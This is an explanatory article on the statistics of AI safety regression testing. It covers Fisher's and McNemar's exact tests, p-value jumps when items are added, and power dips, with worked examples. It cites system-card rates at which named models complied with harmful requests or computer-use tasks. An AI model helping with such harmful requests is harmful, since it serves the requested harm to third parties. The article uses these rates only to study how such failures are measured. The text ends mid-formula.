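# Why a flagged safety regression can lose its significance when the evaluation set grows

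## Comparing two model versions with an exact test

Before AI developers release a new version of a model, they run it on safety evaluations, which are suites of test prompts or tasks called items. A response that the graders judge unsafe is a failure. Developers usually run the previous version on the same suite for comparison. A true rise in the failure rate from the old version to the new one is a regression. The observed failure counts are only a rough guide to whether there is a regression, because a suite holds a small sample of the requests a model will meet in use, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A new version that is no worse than the old one will therefore sometimes fail more items by luck. A significance test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If that would happen rarely enough, the developer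 flags a regression.

Suppose a developer gets such a flag, adds items to the suite to be surer, repeats the test and finds that the difference is no longer significant. (The reverse also happens: a difference becomes significant only after the suite grows.) The first verdict may still have been right. A flag can disappear for several reasons. Failures come in whole numbers, so on a small suite the p-value moves in jumps, and one extra item can change the verdict. The difference between the versions may also be smaller on the new items by chance. And the new items may test different behavior from the old ones, in which case the two verdicts concern different failure rates.

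### The table and the basic terms

The exact test uses a 2×2 table, with one row for each model version and one column for each outcome. The counts here are hypothetical.

| | Failed | Passed | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Old version | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The test starts from the null hypothesis that there is no regression, meaning the new version's true failure rate is no higher than the old one's. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as unfavorable to the new version as the one observed. Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a significance level, often 0.05, and then flags a regression if the p-value is at or below it.

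The level of the test is the highest false-alarm probability that the developer will allow. The size is the test's actual false-alarm probability, which can be far below the level when counts are small. Power is the probability that the test flags a regression of a stated magnitude. It depends on that magnitude, so a test that nearly always catches a jump from 10% to 60% may nearly always miss a rise from 10% to 15%.

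A test can also be one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test checks only for a rise in the failure rate, while a two-sided test checks for a change in either direction and so needs stronger evidence to flag a rise. The one-sided test is the natural choice for a regression check, if the developer chose it beforehand. Choosing the direction after seeing which version did worse roughly doubles the probability of a false alarm.

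### Fisher's exact test

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed the standard test for such a table in the 1930s. Say that the new version runs on n items and the old version on m items, and that they fail k items between them. If both versions have the same failure probability θ and every outcome is independent of the others, the probability that the new version fails exactly x items and the old version the remaining k − x is

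$$\binom{n}{x}\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}\cdot\binom{m}{k-x}\theta^{k-x}(1-\theta)^{m-k+x}.$$

The trouble is that nobody knows θ. Fisher's way around this was to treat the total k as fixed, and to ask only how those k failures fall between the two versions. The probability of k failures in all n + m runs is

$$\binom{n+m}{k}\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n+m-k}.$$

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels every θ. What remains is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing balls of two colors from an urn without putting them back. The one-sided p-value adds up its terms from the observed count x to the largest possible one:

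$$p=\sum_{i=x}^{\min(n,k)}\frac{\binom{n}{i}\binom{m}{k-i}}{\binom{n+m}{k}}.$$

In the constructed table, n and m are both 10, and k and x are both 4. There are C(20,4) = 4,845 ways to spread four failures over twenty runs, and C(10,4) = 210 of them put all four on the new version. No outcome is more extreme, so the sum has one term, and p = 210/4845 = 0.043. The developer flags a regression at the 0.05 level.

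Another 1,200 of the 4,845 arrangements give the new version three failures and the old version one, so the p-value for that result is 1410/4845, or 0.29. With four failures in total, no p-value between 0.043 and 0.29 is possible. With three, the smallest possible p-value is 120/1140, or 0.105, so on ten items per version the test cannot flag a regression unless the two versions have at least four failures between them.

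The two-sided test gives 0.087 for the same table, which would not be flagged, because it also counts the 210 arrangements that put every failure on the old version. In less symmetrical tables, the two-sided p-value depends on which outcomes in the other direction one counts as equally extreme. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, describe two versions of the two-sided Fisher test in use, and they warn more generally that with counts one cannot always halve a two-sided p-value to get a one-sided one. A developer who reports only "Fisher's exact test, p = 0.06" has not told the reader whether the test was one-sided or two-sided, or which two-sided version was used.

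### What "exact" guarantees

Fay and Hunsberger found at least four meanings of "exact" in the statistical literature. The useful one is that the test is valid: for every level α between 0 and 1, and for every pair of failure rates that the null hypothesis permits,

$$P(p\text{-value}\le\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

Fisher's test has this property at any sample size, without relying on a normal approximation, if its assumptions hold.

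The second sign in the formula is an inequality, so the false-alarm rate can be well below the chosen level. With ten items per version and a level of 0.05, the one-sided Fisher test raises a false alarm at most about 2.1% of the time, and it reaches that rate only when both versions fail about half of their items. If both have a true failure rate of 10%, the false-alarm probability is about 0.45%, less than a tenth of what the developer was willing to accept. This conservatism reduces the test's power. If the old version truly fails 10% of the time and the new one 40%, the test flags this severe regression only 29% of the time. Statisticians have long disputed whether a test should treat the total number of failures as fixed, partly because of this loss of power.

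Letting a random number decide the borderline cases can raise the test's size to the level, and one of the four meanings of "exact" refers to tests of this kind. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 1 event in 6 trials against 7 in 9, tested at a one-sided level of 0.025. The randomized test rejects the null hypothesis 70.3% of the time on these data, so two analysts who each run it have a 41.7% chance of reaching opposite verdicts. That is unacceptable for a release decision, and in practice people accept a size below the level.

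Exactness also depends on where the randomness comes from. Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *What is a randomization test?*, separate tests based on physical randomization, such as drawing lots to assign drugs to patients, from tests that rest only on the assumption that the units being compared are interchangeable, though the arithmetic can be identical. In their example, six wards of a Melbourne hospital lost their weekend allied health services one at a time, in an order the researchers had drawn at random. To test whether patients then stayed longer, one can shuffle the data and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. When Zhang and Zhao shuffled only the order of the wards, a simple comparison of averages gave a p-value of 0.083. When they instead shuffled the months of admission, which no one had randomized, the p-value fell below 0.0001.

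Comparisons of model versions usually rely on an assumption of independence, which is a weaker basis for Fisher's exact test than random assignment. A developer could split a pool of items at random between the two versions, and the random split would then justify the test. More often, someone writes or collects items, runs both versions on all of them and assumes that the outcomes behave like independent draws. Items that resemble one another can violate that assumption, and an exact test does not correct for this.

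### When both versions run on the same items

Running both versions on the same items makes the data paired, and Fisher's derivation, which treats the two rows of the table as separate samples, no longer fits. Some prompts are hard and tend to defeat both versions, while others defeat neither. A paired table keeps track of this by counting items according to what each version did:

| | Old version failed | Old version passed |
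|---|---|---|
| New version failed | a | b |
| New version passed | c | d |

Only b and c carry information about a difference. An item that both versions fail adds one failure to each side, and an item that both pass adds none. The b + c items on which the versions disagree are the discordant pairs. If the two versions are equally safe, swapping their labels should make no difference, so each discordant pair is as likely to count against the new version as against the old one. It behaves like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test therefore asks how often b + c fair coins would give at least b heads:

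$$p=P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(b+c,\tfrac12)\ge b\big).$$

Suppose both versions in the constructed table were tested on the same ten items. The old version failed none of them, so b = 4 and c = 0, and p is the chance of four heads in four tosses, 1/16 or 0.0625. The regression is no longer flagged, although the counts are the same. Fisher's 0.043 applies when each version has its own ten items, while McNemar's test is the right one for shared items. At the 0.05 level, the smallest result that raises a flag under McNemar's test is five discordant pairs, all against the new version.

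On larger suites pairing often works in the other direction, because it removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%. If each task counts once and anything short of a refusal is a failure, that makes 14 failures against 23. Fisher's one-sided test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.08. The McNemar p-value depends on how many failures the two models shared, which the totals don't show. It could be anywhere from 0.002, if Opus 5.5 failed all 14 of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 failed and nine more, to about 0.09, if the models failed entirely different tasks. The test flags a regression only if they shared at least seven failures.

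Even converting the percentages to counts is a little uncertain here. Anthropic gives a refusal rate of 82.6% for a third model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which would be 92.5 tasks out of 112. So at least that figure is probably an average over more than one run of each task, and averages can't be entered in a table of passes and failures without further work.

Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) used McNemar's test in *Latent Cache Flow* to compare two ways for language models to pass information to each other, scored on the same 5,899 questions. The share of exactly correct answers differed by 4.75 percentage points, with a p-value of about 4 in a trillion. With ten shared items, the exact test cannot produce a p-value below 1/1024.

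### A published comparison

Developers often compare model versions in a system card, a document released with a model that describes how it was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the harmless response rate on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. This is the share of prompts on which the model did not help with the requested harm. The failure rate is 100% minus this rate.

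| Model | Harmless response rate, no system prompt | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 5.33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 3.66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 3.06% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the failure rate rose by 2.27 percentage points, or about three quarters of its earlier value. The intervals are far from overlapping, and the difference would be significant under any reasonable test. The difference nearly disappears on the claude.ai website, where the company's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) apply. The harmless rates there were 99.53% and 99.54%.

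The table gives rates without counts, and its caption does not define the ± figures. If they are ordinary 95% margins for independent responses, they correspond to roughly 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and 26,000 from Fable 5. Such a large difference between two versions on the same suite may mean that Anthropic ran them a different number of times or calculated the margins differently. In either case, an outsider cannot reliably rebuild the 2×2 table, let alone the paired one. Anthropic also notes that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the evaluation, so an unchanged model's published failure rate can vary from card to card.

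The same card reports a smaller evaluation of child safety in long conversations, where the rate of appropriate responses was 84% (± 6%) for Fable 5.1 and 88% (± 5%) for Fable 5. This four-point drop is larger than the one on single requests, but Anthropic describes the results as within the margin of error, which is fair given those intervals. If they are ordinary 95% margins, the evaluation probably used about 150 conversations per model. With a sample that small, a handful of further failures or a few dozen more conversations could change the conclusion.

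## Why one added item can remove a flag

In a constructed example, the old and new versions each run on a separate set of 15 items. The new version fails four and the old version fails none. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.0498, so the developer flags a regression at the 0.05 level. The developer then gives each version one more item, and both versions pass. The p-value rises to 0.0506, so the regression is no longer flagged.

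Here the extra passes alone removed the flag. A two-sided test also counts results in which the old version did worse, and one added item can remove a flag by changing which of those results count. On any test, a flag can also disappear because the new version does better on the added items by luck.

### Items that both versions pass

With n items per version and all four failures on the new one, Fisher's sum has a single term:

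$$p=\frac{\binom{n}{4}}{\binom{2n}{4}}=\frac{n}{2n}\cdot\frac{n-1}{2n-1}\cdot\frac{n-2}{2n-2}\cdot\frac{n-3}{2n-3}.$$

The product is the probability that four failures, assigned at random one at a time to the 2n runs, all go to the new version. The first goes to the new version with probability one half. Of the 2n − 1 runs left, only n − 1 belong to the new version, so the probability for the second failure is slightly below one half. The last factor is 7/17, or about 0.41, with ten items per version and 0.499 with a thousand. As n grows, every factor after the first rises toward one half, so p rises toward 1/16, or 0.0625. For x failures against none, the same argument gives a limit of 2⁻ˣ.

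These are Fisher's one-sided p-values for three constructed results, as the number of passed items grows:

| Items per version | 4 failures against 0 | 5 against 0 | 6 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0433 | 0.0163 | 0.0286 |
| 15 | 0.0498 | 0.0211 | 0.0400 |
| 16 | 0.0506 | 0.0217 | 0.0415 |
| 50 | 0.0587 | 0.0281 | 0.0559 |
| 100 | 0.0606 | 0.0297 | 0.0592 |
| Limit | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.0625 |

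The limit is also a ceiling. If the versions have equally many items and the new one has more failures, an item that both pass never lowers the p-value. To see why, let k be the total number of failures and i the number that fall on the new version. When n grows by one, the probability of each i changes by a factor proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(n+1-i)(n+1-k+i)}.$$

The two terms in the denominator have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when the failures split evenly. Each such item therefore shifts probability from even splits to lopsided ones.

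A developer can quickly check whether adding items that both versions pass could remove a flag. The check is to calculate the probability of getting at least as many heads as the new version has failures when one fair coin is tossed for each failure in either version. If that probability is at or below the significance level, no number of such items can remove the flag. At the 0.05 level, the flag is safe with five failures in the new version against none in the old, and also with ten against three, where the p-value can't rise above 0.046. With four against none, the flag is lost at 16 items per version, and with six against one, it is lost at 27.

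*Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984), a defense of Fisher's test, gives the limit in a form that also covers sets of unequal size. If the new version accounts for a share q of all runs in a large suite, each failure comes from that version with probability q. The p-value for four failures against none therefore approaches (2/3)⁴, or 0.20, when the new version has twice as many items as the old, and (1/3)⁴, or 0.012, when it has half as many.

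A large suite still has the small-sample problem if failures are rare. Yates points out that disagreements between rival tests depend mainly on the smallest expected count in the table, and much less on the total number of observations. If two versions together produce four failures in 2,000 runs, the expected count is only two per version.

P-values of 0.0498 and 0.0506 provide practically the same evidence. Yates blamed much of the confusion about exact tests on fixed levels such as 5%, and wanted statisticians to always report the p-value itself for count data. Kartsonaki and Cox (2020), in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, agree that fixed levels are irrelevant to interpreting data, but make an exception for repeated yes-or-no decisions such as routine screening. A release check is closer to screening because the developer has to set a threshold, and some results will fall just above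 or below it.

### Shared items

If both versions were tested on the same items, McNemar's one-sided p-value for four discordant pairs in one direction and none in the other would be 1/16 at every suite size, so the developer would not have flagged a regression in the first place. Fisher's p-value rises toward 1/16 as the suite grows, because a table of mostly passes contains little information beyond which version produced each failure.

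The two tests also respond differently to the added item. This table shows what one more shared item does to the constructed result:

| Result on the 16th item | Fisher, one-sided | Exact McNemar, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| (Before adding it) | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| Both versions pass | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Both versions fail | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| Only the new version fails | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Only the old version fails | 0.166 | 0.188 |

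Adding an item that both versions fail raises the p-value from Fisher's test much more than adding one that both pass. Neither affects McNemar's test. So a developer who wrongly uses Fisher's test on shared items can lose a flag because of an added item on which the versions behaved identically.

*Paired categorical data* (Lydersen, 2022) uses a real trial as a teaching example, and the trial's counts match those in the row where both versions fail. Sixteen people with irritable bowel syndrome tried both a probiotic and a placebo. Eleven got satisfactory relief from neither, one from both, four from the placebo alone and none from the probiotic alone. Lydersen reports a p-value of 0.0625 from the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. This p-value is two-sided and equals the one-sided exact value only by coincidence. It would have been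 the same with 1,200 concordant patients (those with the same outcome on both treatments) instead of 12.

Kartsonaki and Cox note that discarding concordant pairs, here the items on which both versions pass or both fail, has long caused unease. The unease is greatest when there are many such pairs, since a long run of identical outcomes looks like evidence that the two treatments are equivalent. Their answer starts from a model in which each item has its own unknown difficulty and the new version shifts the log-odds of failure by the same amount on every item. Comparing outcomes only among items with the same total number of failures removes the unknown difficulties. Items with zero or two failures leave nothing to compare, because both versions had the same outcome. An item that both versions pass may be so easy that no version would fail it. Kartsonaki and Cox add that concordant pairs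 can yield some information if one assumes that the difficulties do not vary too widely.

They do matter for the size of the difference. If the new version alone fails b items out of m and the old version alone fails c, the estimated rise in the failure rate is (b − c)/m, and Kartsonaki and Cox give its variance as

$$\frac{\pi_D-\varphi^2}{m},$$

where π_D is the probability that an item is discordant and φ is the true rise. With four discordant pairs against none, the estimated rise is 25 percentage points on 16 items, with a standard error of about 11. On 1,000 items it is 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.2. Estimate and error shrink together, and their ratio moves only from 2.3 to 2.0. The evidence that the new version is worse has barely changed, but a rise of 25 points could stop a release and a rise of 0.4 points might not.

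### One more run of one version

So far, both versions ran the added item. If only one version gets an extra run, the one-sided Fisher p-value can move only in the expected direction. For the new version, an extra failure never raises the p-value and an extra pass never lowers it.

We can prove this with the urn from the derivation of Fisher's test. The urn holds one red ball for each run of the new version and one blue ball for each run of the old version. We draw k balls to represent the failures, and the p-value is the probability that at least x of them are red.

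If the new version passes one more item, the urn gains a red ball and the number of draws stays at k. Suppose we draw k balls from this larger urn and, if the extra ball is among them, swap it for a random ball from those still in the urn. The result is a fair draw from the original urn. The swap replaces a red ball with a red or blue one, so it cannot increase the number of red balls. The draw from the larger urn therefore always has at least as many red balls as the resulting draw from the original urn, so adding the item cannot lower the probability of drawing at least x red balls.

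If the new version instead fails one more item, the urn again gains a red ball, but now there are k + 1 draws, and the p-value is the probability of drawing at least x + 1 red balls. Setting aside one of the drawn balls (the added ball if it was drawn, otherwise a random one) leaves a fair draw of k balls from the original urn. This removes at most one red ball, so whenever the larger draw has at least x + 1 red balls, the smaller one has at least x, and the p-value therefore cannot rise.

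By the same argument, the old version's failures never lower the p-value and its passes never raise it. An item that both versions pass therefore has opposing effects on the p-value. In the ten-item table, where the new version fails four items and the old version fails none, the p-value is 0.043. Adding a pass for the new version alone raises it to 0.055, which is enough to remove the flag. Adding a pass for the old version alone lowers it to 0.035. Adding both passes raises it slightly, to 0.045.

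### Results in the opposite direction

With a two-sided test, however, adding one item can make the p-value jump. The new item slightly shifts the probabilities of all possible results. If a result in the opposite tail, where the old version did worse, was just short of counting as extreme, it can now count, which adds its whole probability to the p-value.

In a constructed example, the new version fails four of nine items and the old version fails none of ten. The common form of the two-sided Fisher test adds the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one. The probability that all four failures fall on the new version by chance is 0.033, and the probability that they all fall on the old version is 0.054. The second result is more probable, so the test excludes it and the two-sided p-value is 0.033. Now the new version passes a tenth item, which gives the earlier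 ten-item table. Both results have a probability of 0.043, so the test includes both and the p-value jumps to 0.087. The one-sided p-value rises only from 0.033 to 0.043, so the one-sided test still flags the regression.

Yates gives a larger example that uses a slightly different rule, which counts every result at least as far from the expected number as the observed one. In terms of model versions, the new version fails 14 of 59 items and the old version fails none of 20. If the versions were equally safe, we would expect about 3.54 of the 14 failures to come from the old version. The observed zero is 3.54 below that, so above the expected number only results of eight or more failures are far enough away to count. If one item is added and the new version passes it, the expected number falls to exactly 3.5. Seven failures are now exactly as far away as zero, so they count too, and the two-sided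 p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.036. Doubling the one-sided p-value instead gives 0.021 before the addition and 0.023 after. Yates thought this contrast was enough to condemn the distance rule on common-sense grounds.

Dupont (1986), in *Sensitivity of Fisher's exact test to minor perturbations in 2×2 contingency tables*, compared 920 pairs of similar tables and found that such fluctuations were frequent over a wide range of sample sizes and significance levels. In one example, increasing the denominator of one treatment group by 1% cut the two-sided p-value by 32%, although the success rate in that group fell by only 0.1%. With success rates unchanged, both groups would have to be 20% larger to produce the same gain in significance. Dupont attributed the drop to small changes in the probabilities of unobserved events. He found the doubled one-sided p-value more consistent, though using it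 has drawbacks too.

Two-sided tests can disagree about which results count as "extreme". Kulinskaya (2008), in *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions*, reviews six statistics that people have used to rank 2×2 tables. All six give the same one-sided test, because more failures on the new version are always worse, but they can rank results on the other side differently. One of Kulinskaya's tables has five failures in 30 runs, with nine runs in one group and 21 in the other. Suppose the group of nine is the new version and has four of the failures. Ranking results by their probability gives an exact p-value of 0.019. Ranking them by the size of the log odds ratio also counts the result with no failures in the group of nine as more extreme, because its odds ratio is zero and the logarithm is infinite. That result adds 0.143, so the exact p-value for the same data becomes 0.16.

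Larger counts do not always help. Fay and Hunsberger discuss a comparison of 7 events in 262 trials with 30 in 494, for which the common two-sided Fisher test gives a p-value of 0.04996. This rejects an odds ratio of 1, which would mean equal rates. But the same method does not reject an odds ratio of 0.99 (p = 0.05005) or 1.01 (p = 0.05006), so the values it fails to reject have a small gap at equality. Thulin and Zwanzig (2017) prove a related result in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions*. For distributions with a single unknown parameter, a class of two-sided tests assigns different p-values to indistinguishable models.

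A confidence interval printed next to the p-value may not settle the matter either. *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data* (Fay, 2010) explains that the most common exact tests and the most common exact intervals use different definitions of "two-sided". A report can therefore show a significant difference beside an interval that includes the value for no difference. A developer who sees this after adding an item may be seeing only a mismatch between two formulas.

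The oddest case comes from *Problems with Binomial Two-Sided Tests and the Associated Confidence Intervals* (Vos and Hudson, 2008), with numbers from Fay and Hunsberger. If the new version passes 5 of 9 items and the old version passes 7 of 7, the two-sided p-value is 0.0496. Running the old version on an eighth item removes the flag whether it passes or fails. If it fails, the p-value rises to 0.172, as expected, since the old version now looks a little worse. But if it passes, the p-value also rises, to 0.0510.

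This test is unconditional, meaning that, unlike Fisher's test, it does not treat the total number of failures as fixed. It ranks every possible pair of counts by a score statistic, roughly the difference in rates divided by its standard error. The p-value is the highest probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, across all failure rates the two versions could share. Adding an eighth item for the old version expands the grid of possible results from 10 by 8 to 10 by 9 and changes their ranking. The same irregularity can make such a test less powerful on a larger sample. One-sided Fisher p-values for these counts are 0.069 at first, 0.053 if the old version passes the eighth item and 0.183 if it fails. These change in the right direction, as the urn argument guarantees, but none is low enough to raise a flag.

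Vos and Hudson trace the problem to tests that do not require equal probability in each tail. Statisticians use such tests, despite the odd p-values, because they yield less conservative confidence intervals. That advantage does not seem worth the odd p-values in a regression check, where a one-sided test is the natural choice anyway.

### Luck in the added items

So far we have considered changes of only one or two items. When a developer doubles a suite, chance usually matters much more than the jumps caused by discrete scores, and it would still matter if the scores were continuous.

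Suppose the first set of items gives a result exactly at the two-sided 0.05 threshold. Under a normal approximation, the estimated difference is then 1.96 standard errors above zero. Write z₁ = 1.96 for this result and z₂ for the result on a second set of the same size, also measured in standard errors. The result on the two sets together is

$$z=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The combined result is still significant in the same direction if z is at least 1.96, which requires

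$$z_2\ge1.96(\sqrt2-1)\approx0.81.$$

The second set therefore only has to show a difference a little under half as large as the first set's, and that difference need not be significant by itself.

The probability that z₂ exceeds 0.81 depends on the true difference. If the true difference equals the first estimate, z₂ varies around 1.96 with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability is 0.87. But the first estimate is uncertain too. A flat prior, which treats all values of the true difference as equally plausible before the first test, allows for this. The true difference then varies around the estimate with a standard deviation of 1, so the standard deviation of z₂ grows to √2 and the probability falls to 0.79. If there is no true difference, z₂ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability is 0.21.

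The same calculation for stronger first results gives:

| First two-sided p-value | True difference equals the estimate | Flat prior | No true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 0.001 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | 0.70 |

Even if the regression is exactly as large as it looked, a borderline flag has about a one-in-eight chance of disappearing when the suite doubles in size. For a result exactly at the one-sided 0.05 threshold, the three probabilities are 0.83, 0.75 and 0.25.

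As the last column of the table shows, a flag at 0.001 survives doubling 70% of the time even if nothing is wrong with the new version, because the combined suite still contains the chance results that produced the flag. Surviving the addition is therefore much weaker evidence of a regression than a significant result on the new items alone. The probabilities assume a single retest at a planned size. Repeated checking needs a different kind of test.

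The flat prior probably overestimates how often a borderline flag survives. Developers look hardest at comparisons that came out significant, and chance tends to exaggerate the difference in those. If most updates cause little or no regression, a borderline flag will survive less than 79% of the time.

A flag that sits exactly on the threshold is more likely to be lost when fewer items are added. If the developer adds 10% more items and the true difference equals the estimate, the flag remains with probability 0.62. As the addition shrinks further, this probability approaches one half, because almost any unfavorable result on the new items raises the p-value above 0.05. However, a very small addition hardly changes the evidence, so the p-value will usually stay close to 0.05.

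For the constructed ten-item suites, where the new version failed four items and the old version none, exact counts can replace the normal approximation. Suppose the developer tests each version on ten more items of its own and repeats the one-sided Fisher test on all 20 items per version. If the true failure rates are 30% for the new version and 10% for the old, the regression loses its flag with probability 0.25. If both versions truly fail 20% of the time, the first flag was a false alarm, and the retest removes it with probability 0.69.

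## Why a larger set can be less likely to catch a real regression

A test's power generally rises as the suite grows, but because results are counted in whole numbers, adding a few cases can lower it. The slightly larger suite is then less likely to catch a real regression.

In a constructed case, the old version truly fails 5% of the time and the new one 30%. With 15 separate items per version, a one-sided Fisher test at the 0.05 level flags this regression 43% of the time. With 16 items the rate falls to 38%, and it doesn't exceed 43% until there are 18. The rate falls because four failures for the new version against none for the old is significant with 15 items per version but not with 16, and at these failure rates that result occurs about one time in ten.

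### How the cutoff moves

The pattern is easiest to see in the exact McNemar test. For each number of discordant pairs, the cutoff is the smallest count against the new version that gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less. The power column in this constructed table assumes that each discordant pair has an 80% chance of going against the new version.

| Discordant pairs | Needed for a flag | Size | Power |
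|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.020 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.62 |

Going from five pairs to seven cuts the power by more than a third. With seven pairs, six against the new version would give a p-value of 8/128, or 0.0625, so all seven must go against it to raise a flag. With eight pairs, seven are enough (9/256, or 0.035), and the power more than doubles. As pairs are added, the power repeatedly falls and then jumps, in a sawtooth pattern.

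Each added pair does one of two things. Write X for the number of pairs against the new version, with a subscript for how many pairs there are in all, and π for the probability that a discordant pair goes against the new version. If the cutoff stays at c, then

$$P(X_{n+1}\ge c)=P(X_n\ge c)+\pi\,P(X_n=c-1).$$

A result that was one short can now reach the cutoff, and no existing flag can disappear, so power rises. If the cutoff moves up to c + 1, then

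$$P(X_{n+1}\ge c+1)=P(X_n\ge c)-(1-\pi)\,P(X_n=c).$$

When adding a pair raises the cutoff from c to c + 1, a result that was one short of c can only reach c, which is no longer enough. A result that was exactly at c keeps its flag only if the new pair also goes against the new version. The developer can therefore lose a flag but cannot gain one, so power falls.

Setting π to one half in the same formulas gives the size, so size and power rise and fall together. The formulas also explain the shape of the teeth. When π is 0.8, gains are weighted by 0.8 and losses by only 0.2, so power jumps up and then slides down. When π is small, power climbs slowly and drops suddenly.

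### One failure rate against a fixed standard

The sawtooth also appears when a developer tests a single version against a fixed failure rate. SAS, a maker of statistical software, documents it with an airline that wants to show that a new schedule has cut late arrivals. The old rate was 30%, the airline expects 20%, and it wants an 80% chance of a significant result from a one-sided exact test at the 0.05 level. These are some of the sample sizes that SAS lists:

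| Flights | Most late arrivals that still count as significant | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 26 | 0.034 | 0.752 |
| 119 | 27 | 0.048 | 0.804 |
| 122 | 27 | 0.033 | 0.762 |
| 123 | 28 | 0.047 | 0.812 |
| 129 | 29 | 0.036 | 0.794 |
| 130 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.838 |
| 133 | 30 | 0.035 | 0.803 |

An airline that observed 119 flights and then added three to be safe would be less likely to prove its point. The power stays above 0.8 only from 130 flights onward. SAS refers readers to Chernick and Liu (2002), who studied this effect for a single proportion. NCSS, another statistics package, has a support note called *saw tooth power function* for customers who ask about the jagged curve.

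The peaks fall at the same sample sizes whatever the true rate is, because the cutoff depends only on the null hypothesis and the level. A planner can therefore aim for a peak without knowing how large the improvement will be, but the height of the peak does depend on the true rate. According to SAS, 119 flights give a power of about 0.92 if the true rate is 18%, and only 0.62 if it is 22%. A guess that is off by two percentage points therefore does more harm than landing at the bottom of a tooth, which here lowers power by about four or five points.

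The SAS example tests for a fall in the rate, whereas a safety check looks for a rise from a low rate, so the teeth in the power curve point the other way. A'Hern (2001) gives a medical example, a small trial designed to distinguish a 20% response rate from a 5% one. A standard planning method based on the normal approximation recommends 34 patients for 90% power at a one-sided level of 0.05. With 34 patients, the best cutoff is five responses, and an exact calculation gives a power of only about 84%.

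If a version that should fail 5% of items actually fails 20%, the exact power to detect the regression first reaches 90% at 38 items and rises to 92% at 40. At 41 items, five failures are no longer significant, so power drops to 86%. It rises back above 90% at 45 items and stays there.

A test based on the normal approximation does not avoid this problem. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, compared the exact one-sided test with the score test, which measures the observed rate's distance from the null rate in standard errors. In the cases they plotted, the score test had more power only at sample sizes where its false-alarm rate was above the chosen level. At the other plotted sample sizes, the two tests had the same false-alarm rate and power.

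### Two versions with separate items

Fay and Hunsberger found a comparison of two groups in which an extra observation lowers the power whatever the true rates are. They use the one-sided Fisher test at a level of 0.025, with four observations in each group. Applied to model versions, the only result that raises a flag is four failures out of four for the new version and none for the old. If the true failure rates are θ_N for the new version and θ_O for the old, the power is

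$$\theta_N^4\,(1-\theta_O)^4.$$

Suppose the old version gets a fifth item. The test still flags only the most extreme result, which now requires the old version to pass five items instead of four. This multiplies the power by 1 − θ_O, which is less than one unless the old version never fails. Giving the fifth item to the new version instead also lowers the power, since the new version then has to fail all five.

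The extra item lowers the p-value of the most extreme result from 1/70 to 1/126, but that result was already significant, so this adds no new flag. The next most extreme results are still not significant at the 0.025 level, with p-values of 0.048 for three failures against none and 0.040 for four against one. At a level of 0.05, both would become flags and the same added item would raise the power. Where power dips therefore depends on the significance level as well as on the counts.

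Here are the figures for a constructed regression from a 10% failure rate to a 90% one, still at the 0.025 level:

| Items for new and old version | Failures that raise a flag (new–old) | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4–0 | 0.4% | 43% |
| 4 and 5 | 4–0 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 5 and 5 | 5–0, 5–1, 4–0 | 1.1% | 74% |

Fay and Hunsberger also calculated power for the unconditional two-sided test whose p-value rose whether the added item passed or failed. With true pass rates of 40% and 90%, the test has 61.9% power when the first group has nine items and the second has seven. Adding an eighth item to the second group reduces power to 53.7%.

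### When the best possible test gains nothing

The dips in power come from the test's whole-number cutoff, not from a loss of information, since the developer could ignore the added items. A whole-number cutoff must leave part of the allowed false-alarm probability unused, and the unused part changes with every added item. If the test decides borderline results at random, so that its false-alarm probability is always exactly 0.05, the dips disappear. In the McNemar example, power then rises at every step, from 0.38 with five pairs to 0.54 with eight and 0.66 with eleven.

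Even then, an extra observation may add nothing. Finner and Strassburger proved this in 2001 for the randomized version of Fisher's one-sided test. That test is the best of all unbiased tests, meaning those that are never less likely to flag a real regression than to raise a false alarm. Their letter *Binomial Fermat* (2000) outlines the result: for certain levels and sample sizes, adding one observation to one group leaves the power exactly the same for every pair of true rates. The cases are closely related to whole-number solutions of

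$$\binom{x}{n}+\binom{y}{n}=\binom{z}{n},$$

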